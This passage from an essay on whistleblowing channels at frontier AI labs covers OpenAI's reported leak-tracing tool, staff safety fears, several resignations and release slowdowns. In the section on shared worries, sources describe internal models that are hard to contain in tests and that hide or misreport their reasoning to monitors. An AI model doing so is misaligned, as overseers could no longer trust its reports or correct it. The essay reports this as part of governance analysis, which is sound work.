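Getting technical concerns understood seems to have been less of a problem in these cases than the corporate research would suggest. The staff went directly to people who knew the field, and the public accounts don't mention a compliance officer misreading a technical argument. They don't mention the hotline either. People with serious technical concerns seem to have bypassed it, or perhaps those who used it had no need to talk to a reporter.

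The cases include only concerns that someone voiced, so they cannot show failures at the earlier steps. The great majority also come from one company, so they do not establish whether executives at Google DeepMind or Anthropic would have sent the same reply about the schedule.

### How OpenAI looks for leakers

OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays this from a report in The Information, which was based on one unnamed person. By this account, when a news article about the company appears, the team gives the text to the system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It lists the files and channels that contain the same information, and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

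A developer has good reasons to trace some leaks, especially when someone is planting recording devices in its offices. But the same search would work on a hotline report, even one sent through an outside platform that hides the sender's identity, because the system requires only the text.

Access records can be enough to single someone out. Suppose the six people who could have reported the 40-prompt test are equally likely to have done so, and company records show that only one of them reopened the test file in the week before the report. If the reporter had a 90% chance of reopening the file to check her facts, and each of the others had a 20% chance, the probability that this person wrote the report rises to 88%.

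She could protect herself by writing from memory and leaving out the exact figures, but the report would then be harder to act on.

Staff have enough reason to worry if they know that the tool exists and that nobody outside the security team can see what it searches for, even without proof that anyone has used it on a hotline report. The reported phone checks may add to the worry, since people who distrust their work laptop would naturally report from their own phone.

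A developer can deal with much of this while still looking for spies. It could forbid anyone to search for the source of a hotline report, store the reports where the security team's tools cannot reach them, and log every search so that an outside auditor can check. These restrictions would weaken security very little, because no information leaks when a report stays within the company.

### Worries that everyone already shares

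By late 2026, many staff concerns had become public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described models that are hard to contain in tests and that sometimes hide their reasoning or misreport it to monitors. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

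OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

Mills does not say what share of staff "many" is. Two dozen sources would be about 0.24% of the roughly 10,000 people who work at the two companies, although a source can describe the views of a whole team. Korbak and colleagues give a firmer number for a related question, mentioning that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing the development of frontier AI. OpenAI has at least 4,500 staff, so at most 9% signed, but many people agree with petitions they do not sign.

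Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Another Anthropic researcher said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune. He thought companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors.

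Coxon feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks. He did not think Anthropic was cutting corners, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. A hotline could have done almost nothing about his concern, because a compliance officer would have had no event to investigate and Anthropic could not have removed the competition by itself.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned over something closer to a company decision. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI said it continues to improve its safety measures. The board could settle this dispute over strategy, but the directors had little need of an anonymous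 report to learn about it.

A hotline is more useful for reporting the specific facts behind a general worry. The board may know that staff distrust the strongest model, but not that the model hid its reasoning in one test or that the launch document left this out. Each person who saw the test may assume that the directors have heard about it because everyone is discussing the subject. With a written report, staff don't have to rely on that assumption, and there is a record of when the company knew.

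Anonymity best protects someone who writes only "our best model is not safe to release", which gives the board no new information, and least protects someone who can describe the test behind that claim. A developer would do better to survey its staff about general worries, give the board the results, and reserve its strongest protection for the few people who can supply details.

Who receives a report also matters more once staff distrust the executives. An engineer who thinks her leaders will choose profit over safety has little reason to use a channel that sends her report to them. Staff's general worry about their leaders' priorities therefore strengthens the case for a recipient who answers directly to independent directors.

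### Decisions that changed

No public case appears to show a hotline report changing a frontier developer's decision about a model. No developer has published a count of the hotline reports it receives, and OpenAI had not committed to publishing one when Transformer's article appeared in late 2025. Another AI company responded to AIWI's campaign for openness with a cease-and-desist letter, but AIWI's founder declined to name the company.

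Developers have changed their plans for safety reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company later paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

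In the Astra case, OpenAI slowed down because its own risk findings included a danger it could not rule out. This standard is closer to the one NASA applied to Starliner than to the one it applied to Challenger. Staff concerns may have prompted some of the tests, but there is no public evidence that they did.

If executives respond more readily to test results than to worried emails, a hotline can best handle a contested concern by having it tested. A reviewer with the authority to order a test with another 260 prompts could turn the engineer's doubt into evidence that executives already know how to use.

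The public would not currently hear about any successes of this kind, because a company that reran a test after a report has no duty to disclose it and may want to protect the person who complained. But a year after a launch, the company could publish a few sentences on what kind of concern it had received, whether it repeated the test and whether the result changed its decision, without naming the model or the team.
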